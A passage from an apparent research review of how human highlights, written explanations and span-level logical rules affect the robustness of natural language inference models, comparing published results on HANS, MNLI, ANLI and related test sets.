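The first term, CE(x), is the ordinary error on the full input x. L_suff is high when the predictor does worse on the rationale alone than on the full text. L_comp is high when removing the rationale barely worsens the prediction. L_plaus is high when the selector gives a low score s_t to a word that people marked (r*_t = 1). The α values set the importance of each goal. The margins m_s and m_c set the point at which a goal counts as met and training stops optimizing for it.

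In the earlier dogs example, the probability of entailment was 0.90 for the full text, 0.85 for the four-word rationale and 0.40 for the text without it. The corresponding errors are 0.105, 0.163 and 0.916. With both margins at 0.1, L_suff is 0.163 − 0.105 + 0.1 = 0.158. L_comp is 0 because removing the rationale raises the error by far more than the margin, so of the two terms, only L_suff would still change the model.

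To get gradients through the yes-or-no choice of words, the training method also finds which words the selector would keep if its scores shifted slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. It uses the difference between this selection and the original one as an estimate of the gradient.

In these equations, the main prediction uses the full text, so the rationale doesn't limit the evidence available to the predictor, as it would in a select-then-predict model. The plausibility term trains only the selector, so human highlights affect the predictor indirectly, through the texts on which the other two terms train it to make confident or uncertain predictions.

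### Better rationale scores without better answers

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained the system on e-SNLI with and without the three rationale terms. The table gives the value without the terms first. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Test set | Accuracy | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.47% → 90.33% | 0.205 → 0.059 | 0.243 → 0.329 |
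| MNLI | 74.65% → 74.10% | 0.206 → 0.109 | 0.212 → 0.310 |
| HANS | 67.09% → 66.06% | 0.305 → 0.071 | 0.272 → 0.320 |
| MNLI, edited to change the label | 82.66% → 82.11% | 0.226 → 0.091 | 0.210 → 0.321 |
| MNLI, edited without changing the label | 88.72% → 88.37% | 0.201 → 0.050 | 0.249 → 0.329 |

The rationale scores improved on every test set, and accuracy fell slightly on every one. The paper reports no variation between runs, so the one-point drop on HANS could easily be noise. (Its text gives the starting sufficiency on HANS as 0.249, but its tables list that value for a different test set.)

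The gain in agreement with human highlights also carried over to new text. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini highlighted 50 MNLI pairs themselves, and the word-level F1 between the model's rationales and their highlights rose from 0.197 to 0.616. On e-SNLI it rose from 0.254 to 0.792. But the baseline was low, since integrated gradients, applied to an ordinary classifier after training, reached 0.379 on e-SNLI. Without the three rationale terms, nothing trains the baseline's selector if the main prediction uses the full text, so its rationales may have been close to arbitrary.

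Faithfulness improves because the loss includes sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which train the predictor to give its label a high probability when the input is only the rationale and a lower one when the rationale is removed. The same improvement on HANS shows that this behavior generalizes, which is an achievement for a system meant to explain its predictions. But neither score depends on whether the prediction is correct, because both are computed from the probability of the label the model predicted.

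Given the HANS premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced", a model might wrongly answer "entailment" with a probability of 0.95, with "actor danced" in both sentences as its rationale. If the probability is 0.94 on the rationale alone and 0.40 without those words, sufficiency is 0.01 and comprehensiveness is 0.55, both excellent scores. The rationale correctly identifies the words that led the model to the wrong answer.

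Rationale scores are somewhat related to correctness. On e-SNLI, average sufficiency was better when the model was right (0.049) than when it was wrong (0.157), as was word-level F1 with human highlights (0.80 versus 0.70). Comprehensiveness barely differed (0.331 versus 0.306). A developer could perhaps use a poor score as a warning that a prediction is wrong, but this warning nearly disappears across datasets. When the model is trained with the rationale terms, its scores on HANS are almost as good as on e-SNLI, although it gets 34% of HANS pairs wrong and only 10% of e-SNLI pairs.

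The paper reports macro F1 scores on HANS of 28.57 without the rationale terms and 27.75 with them, which are too low to be consistent with its accuracies, and it does not explain why. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. With 66% accuracy on two balanced labels, it can't be lower than about 62, even if all the errors are on one label. Averaging over three labels, with a score of zero for one that never occurs, would lower this minimum only to about 41. At least one of the two measures must therefore have been calculated in an unusual way. The accuracies are plausible for an encoder of this size, but a one-point difference between them is only weak evidence that the rationale terms had an effect.

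### Larger gains on sentiment

Two other studies are more encouraging about highlight supervision under distribution shift, but mainly because of sentiment analysis. Neither tested on HANS.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compared 18 ways to train on highlights. Each minimises

L = L_task + λ Φ(r̂, r*)

where r̂ is the model's importance score for each word, r* is the human marks, and Φ measures how far apart they are. The scores came from gradient × input, from attention or from a trained selector, and each was combined with six versions of Φ. The strictest versions push every marked word towards a score of 1 and every other word towards 0. The most lenient, called order loss, only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones.

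For sentiment, BigBird-Base was trained on short film reviews. One of the best variants, which used gradient × input, left accuracy on similar reviews unchanged at about 94%, but raised it from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. About half an hour of highlighting words in examples that already had labels helped as much on new kinds of review as 24 hours of labelling new examples.

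In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), who call highlights "feature feedback", found larger gains with less data. They trained models on 1,200 film reviews using two methods. In the first, one encoder predicts the label and tags the words people highlighted. The second is a version of FRESH, a select-then-predict model, whose selector learns from the highlights. The second method raised ELECTRA's accuracy on restaurant reviews from 79.0% to 94.7% and BERT's on product reviews from 78.1% to 92.3%, but it didn't improve either encoder's accuracy on tweets.

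### The NLI results

The four studies can be compared on MNLI, which none of them used for training. The table shows the best variant from *ER-Test* and the tagging method from Katakkar and colleagues.

| Study and encoder | Training data | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues, BERT | 550,152 SNLI pairs | 72.3 → 73.2 (accuracy) | 56.8 → 58.4 |
| Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, BigBird | e-SNLI | 74.7 → 74.1 (accuracy) | 67.1 → 66.1 |
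| *ER-Test*, BigBird | e-SNLI | 46.2 → 55.3 (macro F1) | not tested |
| Katakkar and colleagues, BERT | 6,318 e-SNLI pairs | 69.7 → 68.1 (F1) | not tested |
| Katakkar and colleagues, ELECTRA | 6,318 e-SNLI pairs | 86.5 → 81.9 (F1) | not tested |

*ER-Test* is the only study with a large gain from training on highlights, but its baseline is unusually weak. Without highlights, its model scored 76.2 on e-SNLI and 46.2 on MNLI. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini used the same encoder, learning rate and batch size and got macro F1 scores of 90.5 and 74.8, also without highlights. Even the best model in *ER-Test* was almost 20 points behind theirs on MNLI. Highlights may have compensated for a problem in training, which would be useful to know but would be weak evidence that they help a well-trained model. The results also come from only three runs per variant, and the baseline's MNLI score had a standard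 deviation of 4.4 points.

Tests with edited sentences also suggest that the gain was shallow. *ER-Test* used contrast sets, in which small edits to a sentence pair often change the label. The fairest measure is consistency, the share of items for which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. For NLI, consistency was 16.8% for the model trained without highlights and between 14.9% and 19.3% for the gradient and attention variants, although most of these variants labelled more individual pairs correctly. For sentiment, the best variants raised consistency from 73.9% to about 82%.

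The published version of *ER-Test* adds results on simple generated NLI pairs, each designed to test one skill. The table shows how often the models failed. The last column gives the range over five variants that used gradient × input.

| What the pairs test | Failures without highlights | Failures with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| A more general word in the hypothesis | 24.4% | 8.8% to 13.8% |
| One typing error | 15.9% | 9.7% to 12.3% |
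| Negation in the hypothesis | 50.9% | 9.8% to 41.3% |
| Identical premise and hypothesis | 14.2% | 14.3% to 19.4% |
| One entity in the hypothesis switched | 77.2% | 79.9% to 96.4% |

Training on highlights helped with vocabulary, spelling and probably negation, though the negation scores varied greatly between runs. It didn't help with identical sentences, which a competent model should almost never get wrong. The last row is probably the closest to HANS, since switching one entity leaves most of the other words unchanged. No variant did better there than the model without highlights, though these scores also varied a lot.

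Katakkar and colleagues found no reliable benefit for NLI. They used only entailment and contradiction pairs, and tested on MNLI and on SNLI pairs that people had minimally revised to change the label. With the tagging method, BERT's F1 rose from 62.9 to 66.6 on pairs with a revised premise and from 76.9 to 80.5 on pairs with a revised hypothesis, but these gains were not statistically significant. ELECTRA, the stronger encoder, did slightly worse on revised pairs and lost more than four points on each MNLI set.

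The version of FRESH that did well on sentiment did badly on NLI. It scored 11 points lower than the full-input model on ordinary e-SNLI pairs with either encoder. With ELECTRA, it also scored 8 to 11 points lower on all the shifted test sets. A film review usually contains several phrases that reveal the writer's opinion, so the predictor can work without some of them, but dropping one word from a short NLI pair can remove the only evidence.

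### What could explain the disagreement

The results differ most clearly by task. "Wonderful" suggests a positive opinion in almost any review, so a model that learns to rely on it in film reviews can also use it in restaurant reviews. *ER-Test* confirmed this by replacing individual highlights with general lists of sentiment words. A model trained with these lists scored 95.8% on long film reviews, about the same as with individual highlights. No such list could exist for NLI, because "sleeping" supports contradiction when the premise contains "swims" and entailment when it contains "naps".

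Katakkar and colleagues also measured what share of the distinct words in the training data annotators highlighted at least once. It was 21% for film reviews and 80% for the NLI data. If nearly every word is sometimes important, learning which words are important provides little information. Part of this difference must come from the length of the texts, though, since a photo caption has only a handful of content words, while a long review has many that have nothing to do with the writer's opinion.

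The amount of training data explains less than expected about when highlights help. They should help most when labels are scarce, because they narrow down the patterns a model has to consider. The sentiment results fit this, but the NLI results do not. Katakkar and colleagues trained on as few as 1,500 NLI pairs, and at that size ELECTRA scored 82.8 on MNLI without highlights and 77.0 with them. The small but dependable gains came from the study with the most NLI data, by Stacey and colleagues.

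Those gains may come partly from how Stacey and colleagues handled incomplete highlights. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini point out that e-SNLI annotators could leave out valid evidence, for instance by marking only one of several conflicts in a contradiction. A strict loss treats every unmarked word as unimportant, which teaches the model to ignore good evidence. Stacey and colleagues filled some of these gaps with words from the written explanations and left nine of the twelve heads in the final layer unsupervised. In *ER-Test*, the lenient order loss scored highest on MNLI, which is consistent with this explanation, but it beat the next variant by only one point.

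The choice of test set also matters, because a method can fix only the weaknesses that its training data expose. MNLI tests whether a model can handle new genres, and SNLI-hard tests whether it can do without clues in the hypothesis. HANS tests whether it relies on word overlap, which training on highlights may encourage. Katakkar and colleagues measured overlap as the fraction of all words in either the premise or the hypothesis that appear in both.

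| Words counted | Entailment pairs | Contradiction pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Highlighted words only | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The gap in overlap between the labels is 0.09 for all words and 0.21 for highlighted words, so overlap is a better clue to the label among highlighted words than in the full sentences. A model that learns to concentrate on the highlighted words could rely more on overlap, just as human marks drew the VIB selector towards sentences that imitated the claim. The HANS scores show no clear harm from this, but neither study that used HANS reports entailment and non-entailment pairs separately, so the average could hide a stronger bias towards "entailment".

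## Models that write an explanation instead of pointing to words

Training on highlights did little to improve results on HANS. This may be because highlights can't express the relations that HANS tests, or because NLI models learn little from human explanations of any kind. Written explanations help to distinguish between these possibilities because they can express such relations. For the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", a written explanation can state that the actor received the money. It can also add background knowledge that appears in neither sentence.

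Researchers call a model self-rationalising if it outputs both a label and a written explanation. Such a model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the input and on the words already written, so the order of label and explanation matters. For input x, label y and explanation e, the two options are

label first: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

explanation first: p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

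If a model writes the label before the explanation, cutting off the explanation would leave the label unchanged. Writing explanations can then improve the label only through training, where learning to write them changes the same parameters that produce the label. If the model writes the explanation first, the label depends on it, so the explanation can make the label more or less accurate.

### Six models and up to 100,000 explanations

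In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained two sizes each of the text-generating models T5, BART and GPT-2, with between 140 and 774 million parameters. They trained each one on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs, either with labels alone or with labels followed by the human explanations from e-SNLI.

Explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there was little training data. With more data, explanations lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard for most models, though not for BART-large. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every data size. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less.

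Ross and colleagues also shuffled the explanations so that each one was matched with a different pair. The table shows their results for 1,000 training pairs, with changes in percentage points from the label-only score.

| Model | SNLI-hard, labels only | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations | HANS, labels only | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 59.8% | −0.2 | −5.6 | 51.3% | +1.0 | −0.2 |
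| BART-large | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| GPT-2-medium | 48.7% | +0.6 | −3.7 | 52.7% | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| T5-large | 74.3% | −0.1 | −0.8 | 51.5% | −1.1 | +3.0 |

On SNLI-hard, all four models did better with real explanations than with shuffled ones, so the content of the explanations mattered. On HANS, two of the four models did better with explanations that made no sense, and all the label-only scores were close to chance. With so few training pairs, the small changes on HANS probably have little to do with the content of the explanations.

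The T5 result at larger data sizes is harder to dismiss. Of the thousands of clues that Ross and colleagues measured in SNLI, high word overlap had the strongest association with a label, so using it helps a model predict labels. Training on explanations did not change this, since the model still produced the label before the explanation and overlap still predicted the label.

### Explanations written for HANS

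The e-SNLI explanations are about photo captions, and many explain what words mean, for example that playing soccer is playing a sport. Models may learn too little from them about the grammar in HANS. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoided this problem by writing explanations for HANS itself. Their dataset, E-HANS, has 118 templates, each with a matching explanation template. For a passive premise, the explanation includes "addressed is the active form of was addressed by" and then swaps the two people.

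In Zhou and Tan's system, a BERT-based model generates an explanation, and a BERT classifier then reads the premise, the hypothesis and the explanation. They trained the system on 1 to 16 examples per template and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar words and templates.

The generated explanations scored well on BLEU, which rates a text from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference text. With 16 examples per template, BLEU was above 90 for familiar words and templates, and above 60 for familiar words in new templates. Yet in all four conditions, the classifier did worse with generated explanations than an ordinary classifier did without any. When Zhou and Tan supplied the true explanations instead, accuracy rose sharply.

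One of their examples shows how a generated explanation can mislead the classifier. The premise "The chaplains near the singer needed the author" entails the hypothesis "The chaplains needed the author", and the true explanation is that "the chaplains near the singer are still the chaplains". The system had trained on this template but not on these nouns. It wrote that some psychologists were in front of a musician and that some strategists had helped a writer, then ended with "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer".

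None of these five kinds of people is in the input, although a musician and a writer are close to a singer and an author. The ending is a bigger problem because, in E-HANS, "we do not know" appears only in explanations for non-entailment, so a classifier that has learned this will be more likely to predict the wrong label.

When the words were unfamiliar, 99% of the explanations from the plain BERT model named a person or place that was not in the input. Training the model on e-SNLI beforehand reduced this to around 60%. The explanations also often left out "we do not know" where it belonged, especially for new templates.

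Zhou and Tan report that the opposite error, where a generated explanation contains "we do not know" but the true one does not, never happened. Their own examples contradict this, since six of the ten different generated explanations they print contain the phrase for an entailed pair. In one, the system concludes that a technician encouraged a worker and then adds that we do not know whether the technician did.

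The gain from true explanations is weaker evidence than it looks, because a phrase that occurs with only one label partly reveals that label, as the position of the highlights does for neutral pairs in e-SNLI. The classifier could have learned to look for the phrase without learning any grammar. If so, it may have relied too much on generated explanations when they were wrong, which might explain why they didn't help even with familiar words and templates, where they were mostly accurate.

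### Large gains on other adversarial tests

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) came to a much more positive conclusion in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*. Despite the title, they fine-tuned their models rather than just prompting them. They trained on a third of e-SNLI and a third of ANLI's training set. The models learned to answer in the form "No it is neutral because…", with the label before the explanation, as in the study by Ross and colleagues.

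The table shows accuracy with and without explanations for five of the six models. ANLI has three rounds, and in each new round annotators wrote examples to fool a stronger model.

| Model | SNLI-hard | ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 2 | ANLI, round 3 | SNLI pairs edited to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small (60M) | 68.5 → 82.2 | 46.5 → 52.5 | 37.6 → 56.4 | 40.4 → 59.1 | 66.3 → 81.1 |
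| BART-large (400M) | 81.5 → 84.9 | 64.9 → 65.9 | 44.4 → 57.1 | 46.5 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 82.3 |
| T5-large (770M) | 82.1 → 88.7 | 66.1 → 77.2 | 49.2 → 67.8 | 49.4 → 68.0 | 77.1 → 87.3 |
| T5-3B (3B) | 84.0 → 89.7 | 74.9 → 81.8 | 58.9 → 72.5 | 57.9 → 74.8 | 79.3 → 88.3 |
| T0 (11B) | 83.0 → 84.5 | 69.6 → 75.6 | 53.7 → 60.6 | 55.0 → 59.9 | 77.2 → 78.3 |

Explanations raised every one of these scores, often by more than ten points. The results on HANS were mixed.

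| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 2.6 → 0.0 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| BART-large | 85.0 → 90.2 | 27.3 → 63.7 | 22.4 → 63.8 |
| T5-large | 82.9 → 81.3 | 35.6 → 27.6 | 19.6 → 9.9 |
| T5-3B | 94.2 → 94.2 | 46.3 → 30.3 | 38.6 → 17.1 |
| T0 | 97.9 → 95.9 | 20.5 → 37.9 | 24.3 → 53.9 |

Here explanations greatly helped BART-large but helped none of the three T5 models on any of the three heuristics. Kavumba and colleagues say this discrepancy needs further investigation. It matches what Ross and colleagues found for T5, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training set-up.

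The HANS scores are probably for non-entailment pairs only, which would explain how T5-small could score 0%. If so, BART-large may have become better at grammar or merely more likely to answer "non-entailment".

The ANLI gains also need some caution. The models had trained on ANLI, so these results don't show how they perform on an unfamiliar kind of data. T5-small with explanations scored higher on the third round than on the first, and its third-round score also beat that of T5-3B without explanations, a model 50 times its size. Gains this large would be worth reproducing before anyone relies on them.

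### Did the explanations remove the shortcuts?

Kavumba and colleagues believe their models improved because explanations weaken the link between single words and labels. Their main evidence comes from training T0 on hypotheses alone. It scored 63.7% when trained with only labels, so it had learned clues such as "nobody", but it scored 33.1%, which is chance, when trained with explanations.

The hypothesis predicts the label equally well in both cases, but training may have broken down simply because nobody can explain how two sentences are related after seeing only one of them. That failure would not show that a model trained on both sentences ignores the clues in the hypothesis.

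One of their controls makes a breakdown more plausible. Replacing the explanations with random words cut T0's accuracy on ordinary e-SNLI pairs from 91.6% to 0%. Guessing would have scored 33%, so the model must have stopped producing usable labels. In the study by Ross and colleagues, shuffled explanations lowered accuracy on SNLI by at most five points, perhaps because their models also trained on a copy of each pair without an explanation.

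Kavumba and colleagues also measured how strongly words in the hypothesis are associated with labels in the training data. The association between "frowning" and contradiction fell to around zero once the output included an explanation. But adding text after a label doesn't change how often that label occurs with "frowning". The association probably fell because the measurement treated the whole output as the label, and almost every explanation is unique.

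None of this undermines the accuracy gains themselves. It does leave the reason for them open.

### Explaining before answering

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted shortcuts in the training data, so they knew which ones the models could exploit. In one of their e-SNLI training sets, the input was long whenever the premise entailed the hypothesis and short otherwise. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 1,000 such pairs, one to give only the answer and the other to write an explanation first, and tested both on pairs without the pattern.

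| Planted shortcut | Answer only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Length of the input | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| First verb in the present tense | 76.0% | 86.6% |
| First noun in the plural | 69.0% | 85.4% |
| General similarity of content | 70.6% | 89.2% |

On average, the planted shortcuts lowered the ordinary model's score by 20.3 points and the explaining model's by 4.9. Without a planted shortcut, the explaining model scored 2.4 points lower than the ordinary one. This loss was larger for smaller models, and Ludan and colleagues suspect the reason is that smaller models write worse explanations.

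That suspicion fits the E-HANS failure. Zhou and Tan's system also explained first, but its BERT-based generator, trained on at most a few examples per template, wrote nonsense about unfamiliar nouns. Explaining first seems to help only if the model can write a good explanation.

However, the planted shortcuts are easier to unlearn than word overlap. No sensible explanation of an entailment mentions sentence length, so learning to explain makes a model rely less on length. But explanations of entailed pairs, like highlights, often include the words that the two sentences share, so a model could learn to write fluent explanations while still treating overlap as a sign of entailment.

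The source of the explanations also matters. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained models on e-SNLI or on e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. OLMo-7B, trained on 128 examples per label, reached a macro F1 of 51.7 on HANS after e-SNLI and 65.9 after e-FEVER. T5-large, trained on the full datasets, scored higher after e-SNLI (58.2) than after e-FEVER (43.3). A HANS result for one model and one set of explanations may therefore not carry over to another. These scores don't measure the effect of explaining, because there was no label-only version for comparison.

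### Explanations in the prompt

Newer language models can use explanations without further training, by imitating a few solved examples in the prompt. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models this way, with eight examples each. Human explanations lowered the HANS scores of four of the five models. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few human ones raised all five scores, by 3.6 to 7.6 points.

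The human explanations seem to have been poor ones to imitate. After seeing them, the models often just repeated the input as "if [premise], then [hypothesis]". The content of the ChatGPT explanations also mattered. When He and colleagues attached them to the wrong examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations.

In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) repeated the comparison with stronger models, though newer ones have since replaced them. They also asked the model to argue for each possible label before choosing one. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS.

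| Model | No explanation | One explanation | An explanation for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7% | 78.5% | 81.7% |

Writing one explanation helped four of the five models, and arguing for every label helped all five. The models with the lowest starting scores had the most room to improve. For GPT-4o, the differences are smaller than the variation between sets of examples, but explanations clearly helped it on ANLI, where its first-round score rose from 70.7% to 75.6% with one explanation and to 77.4% with one for every label. Arguing for "neutral" or "contradiction" may help on HANS because the model must look for a reason to reject a hypothesis that repeats the premise.

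### What follows for extractive rationales

In two independent studies, T5 models trained on full-sentence explanations also did worse on HANS, even though a full sentence can state who paid whom. Training on explanations that can express the right reason is evidently not enough to make a model learn to use it, so extraction alone can't account for the poor results of highlight supervision on HANS.

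These studies do not show that highlights work as well as written explanations, because none of them trained the same model on the same pairs with each. The closest comparison, on SNLI-hard, is loose. Steering BERT's attention with human explanations removed about 4% of its errors, while Kavumba and colleagues' written explanations removed 28% of the errors of BART-base, a model of similar size. But the training data differed, and Ross and colleagues found that explanations could lower accuracy on the same test set.

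The main advantage of select-then-predict models is that the predictor never receives the text that the selector leaves out. The results also don't test this advantage, because all the models in this section read the whole input. When a model produces the label first, its explanation doesn't influence the answer, however convincing it is. Crowd workers rated the explanations from Kavumba and colleagues' T0 model as comparable to human ones or better, but He and colleagues advise against treating such text as faithful without further testing.

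## Judging spans or facts separately and combining them by rules

Some NLI models make the justification a step in the inference, so that it influences the answer. They divide the premise or the hypothesis into atoms (spans or facts), label each atom separately, and combine the labels into an answer using a fixed rule. A reader can then find the atom that decided the answer.

### Splitting the hypothesis

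A hypothesis often makes several claims. The premise entails the hypothesis only if it entails every claim, but contradicting one claim is enough to contradict the hypothesis. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) introduces SLR-NLI, a model based on these rules.

In one SLR-NLI example, the premise is "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water" and the hypothesis is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". SLR-NLI splits the hypothesis after each noun phrase, which gives "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". Some claims depend on several spans together, so the model also judges every run of two or three neighbouring spans, making nine spans in total.

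BERT encodes the premise together with one span at a time, with the rest of the hypothesis masked. A neutral detector and a contradiction detector, both small networks on top of BERT, each give the span a score between 0 and 1. The prediction is contradiction if any span has a contradiction score above 0.5. Otherwise, it is neutral if any span has a neutral score above 0.5, and entailment if none does.

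SNLI has labels for sentence pairs but not for spans. The model therefore learns from what each sentence label implies about the spans.

| Label of the pair | Target for the contradiction detector | Target for the neutral detector |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | At least one span (y = 1) | No training on this pair |
| Neutral | No span (y = 0) | At least one span (y = 1) |
| Entailment | No span (y = 0) | No span (y = 0) |

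The neutral detector skips contradictions because they may also contain a neutral span. For instance, if the man in the hypothesis walked into the water with his surfboard, the pair would contain both a contradictory span and a neutral one.

For each detector, with a score s_i for span i, training minimises

(max_i s_i − y)²

plus a second term that compares the label with a weighted average over the spans. Using the maximum expresses "at least one" when y is 1 and "none" when y is 0. Suppose the highest neutral score in the wetsuit example is 0.93, for "carrying a surfboard", and the highest contradiction score is 0.08. The rules give neutral, which is correct, and the losses from this formula are small, at 0.005 and 0.006. If the pair's label were entailment, the neutral detector's loss would be 0.86, and training would push the surfboard's score down.

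Longer spans such as "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" should also count as neutral. To keep the explanation short, the model shows a longer span only if no shorter span inside it explains the decision.

### Why the rest of the hypothesis is masked

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, object that BERT mixes information between positions, so if it could read the rest of the hypothesis, its label on "a man" might just be the label of the whole sentence. Their system uses GPT-2, which reads from left to right, so later phrases cannot affect the label on an earlier one.

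In *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared judging each phrase from the phrase alone with adding features from the whole sentence. The added features raised the model's SNLI score from 79.4% to 87.6%, but its F1 agreement with people on which phrases were entailed fell from 82.4 to 69.9. Wu and colleagues say the extra features let the model bypass phrase-level reasoning.

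SLR-NLI showed a milder form of the same tendency, since it relied heavily on its longer spans. Hiding all the longer spans in 10% of training examples raised its span accuracy from 84.8% to 87.9% without improving its sentence accuracy. Span accuracy is how often the model gives the pair's correct label to a span that contains everything an e-SNLI annotator highlighted. The measure ignores all other spans, so a model that marked every part of a neutral hypothesis as neutral would get full credit for that hypothesis.

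### Little accuracy lost, and gains with few examples

SLR-NLI scored 90.33% on SNLI, against 90.77% for ordinary BERT, averaged over five runs. Earlier systems that combined phrase labels by logic had lost much more accuracy, and the one by Feng and colleagues scored 87.8%. Training SLR-NLI on the e-SNLI highlights as well raised its score to 90.49%.

The model was more useful when training data were scarce. The table compares it with BERT after training on 1,000 pairs from SNLI or from SICK, a smaller dataset based on captions and video descriptions. When trained on SNLI, the model also used the human highlights, which SICK doesn't have.

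| Test set | Trained on 1,000 SNLI pairs: BERT → SLR-NLI | Trained on 1,000 SICK pairs: BERT → SLR-NLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 73.90% → 74.05% | 38.17% → 46.88% |
| SNLI-hard | 59.25% → 59.51% | 38.34% → 44.58% |
| MNLI, matched genres | 48.46% → 54.76% | 39.72% → 46.51% |
| MNLI, other genres | 49.17% → 57.05% | 40.90% → 47.85% |
| HANS | 50.27% → 50.00% | 53.22% → 50.61% |

The gains of six to eight points on MNLI are statistically significant. They appear with both training sets, so the highlights can't be the only cause. Judging spans separately probably lets the model learn more from each pair, which matters less when it trains on 550,000 pairs.

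### No gain on HANS

HANS is the only test set in the table on which SLR-NLI did worse than BERT after both kinds of training. Stacey and colleagues explain that every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in its premise, so looking at smaller spans does not help.

For example, the premise might be "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", which splits into the spans "The doctor" and "paid the actor". A careful judge would reject "paid the actor", because nothing in the premise implies that anyone paid the actor. But all three words are in the premise, so a detector that relies on word overlap will accept the span, just as BERT accepts the whole sentence. If every span is misjudged in this way, the rule that combines the labels has no correct label to use.

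In other HANS pairs, judging every short span correctly is not enough to detect that the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" supports both "The actor" and "danced", but not "The actor danced". SLR-NLI also judges the two together as one of its longer spans, but that span is the entire hypothesis, so the model has the same problem as ordinary BERT.

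These results are a weak test, though. Stacey and colleagues report HANS scores only for models trained on 100 or 1,000 pairs. With so little training, the baseline is at chance in three of the four comparisons, so SLR-NLI had almost no above-chance accuracy to lose. The one baseline above chance scored 53.22% after training on 1,000 SICK pairs, and SLR-NLI's 2.6-point drop from that score isn't marked as statistically significant. For comparison, ordinary BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 56.8% in the study that steered BERT's attention. Whether span-level rules help or harm a model that has already learned some grammar remains untested.

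Stacey and colleagues concede a more basic limit. The rules guarantee which spans decided the answer, but a neural network judges each span and may still rely on a shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. They suggest that splitting the text into spans might reduce reliance on the proportion of shared words, but there is no sign of this in the HANS scores.

The spans can still expose errors that a single label would hide. When a premise mentioned a girl and "another person", the model sometimes treated "a man" as a contradiction. It also accepted "a man" as a description of a tattooed basketball player whose gender the premise didn't give. Stacey and colleagues suspect the model had learned gender biases.

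### When one wrong atom decides the answer

Strict rules have a cost as the number of atoms grows. If a model recognises each entailed atom with probability p, and its errors are independent, it recognises an entailed hypothesis with k atoms with probability

p^k

At p = 0.9, this is 73% for three atoms. A mistake on any one of them is enough to lose the correct answer.

Few SNLI hypotheses test this. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) used a trained model to rewrite SNLI hypotheses as lists of separate facts, and 89.2% of the hypotheses in the test set contained only one. (These facts are larger than SLR-NLI's spans, which can be as short as "a man".) On the 149 hypotheses with three facts, a small encoder trained on single facts found only 20.7% of the entailed hypotheses under the strict rules, although it was right every time it answered "entailment". p^k would give the same recall if the model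 recognised each fact 59% of the time.

The table shows the overall accuracy of three ways to reach an answer with that encoder. The first judges the hypothesis as a whole, and the third sums each label's probability across all the facts and picks the label with the largest total.

| Method | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hypothesis | 91.1% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Separate facts, strict rules | 91.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
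| Separate facts, summed probabilities | 91.2% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

Summing the probabilities for each label prevents a single mistake from determining the answer, but it also drops the rule that one contradicted fact contradicts the whole hypothesis. One of Huang's examples is the hypothesis "Men are throwing books and talking outside in a courtyard", where the premise contradicts the throwing and supports the other two facts. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.05, the total is 1.85 for entailment and 1.00 for contradiction. The model would output "entailment" even though it had classified all three facts correctly.

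The softer rules of Wu and colleagues avoid this. They score entailment by the geometric mean of the atoms' entailment probabilities and contradiction by the single highest contradiction probability. For the same three facts, this gives

entailment: (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9)^(1/3) = 0.34

contradiction: max(0.9, 0.05, 0.05) = 0.9

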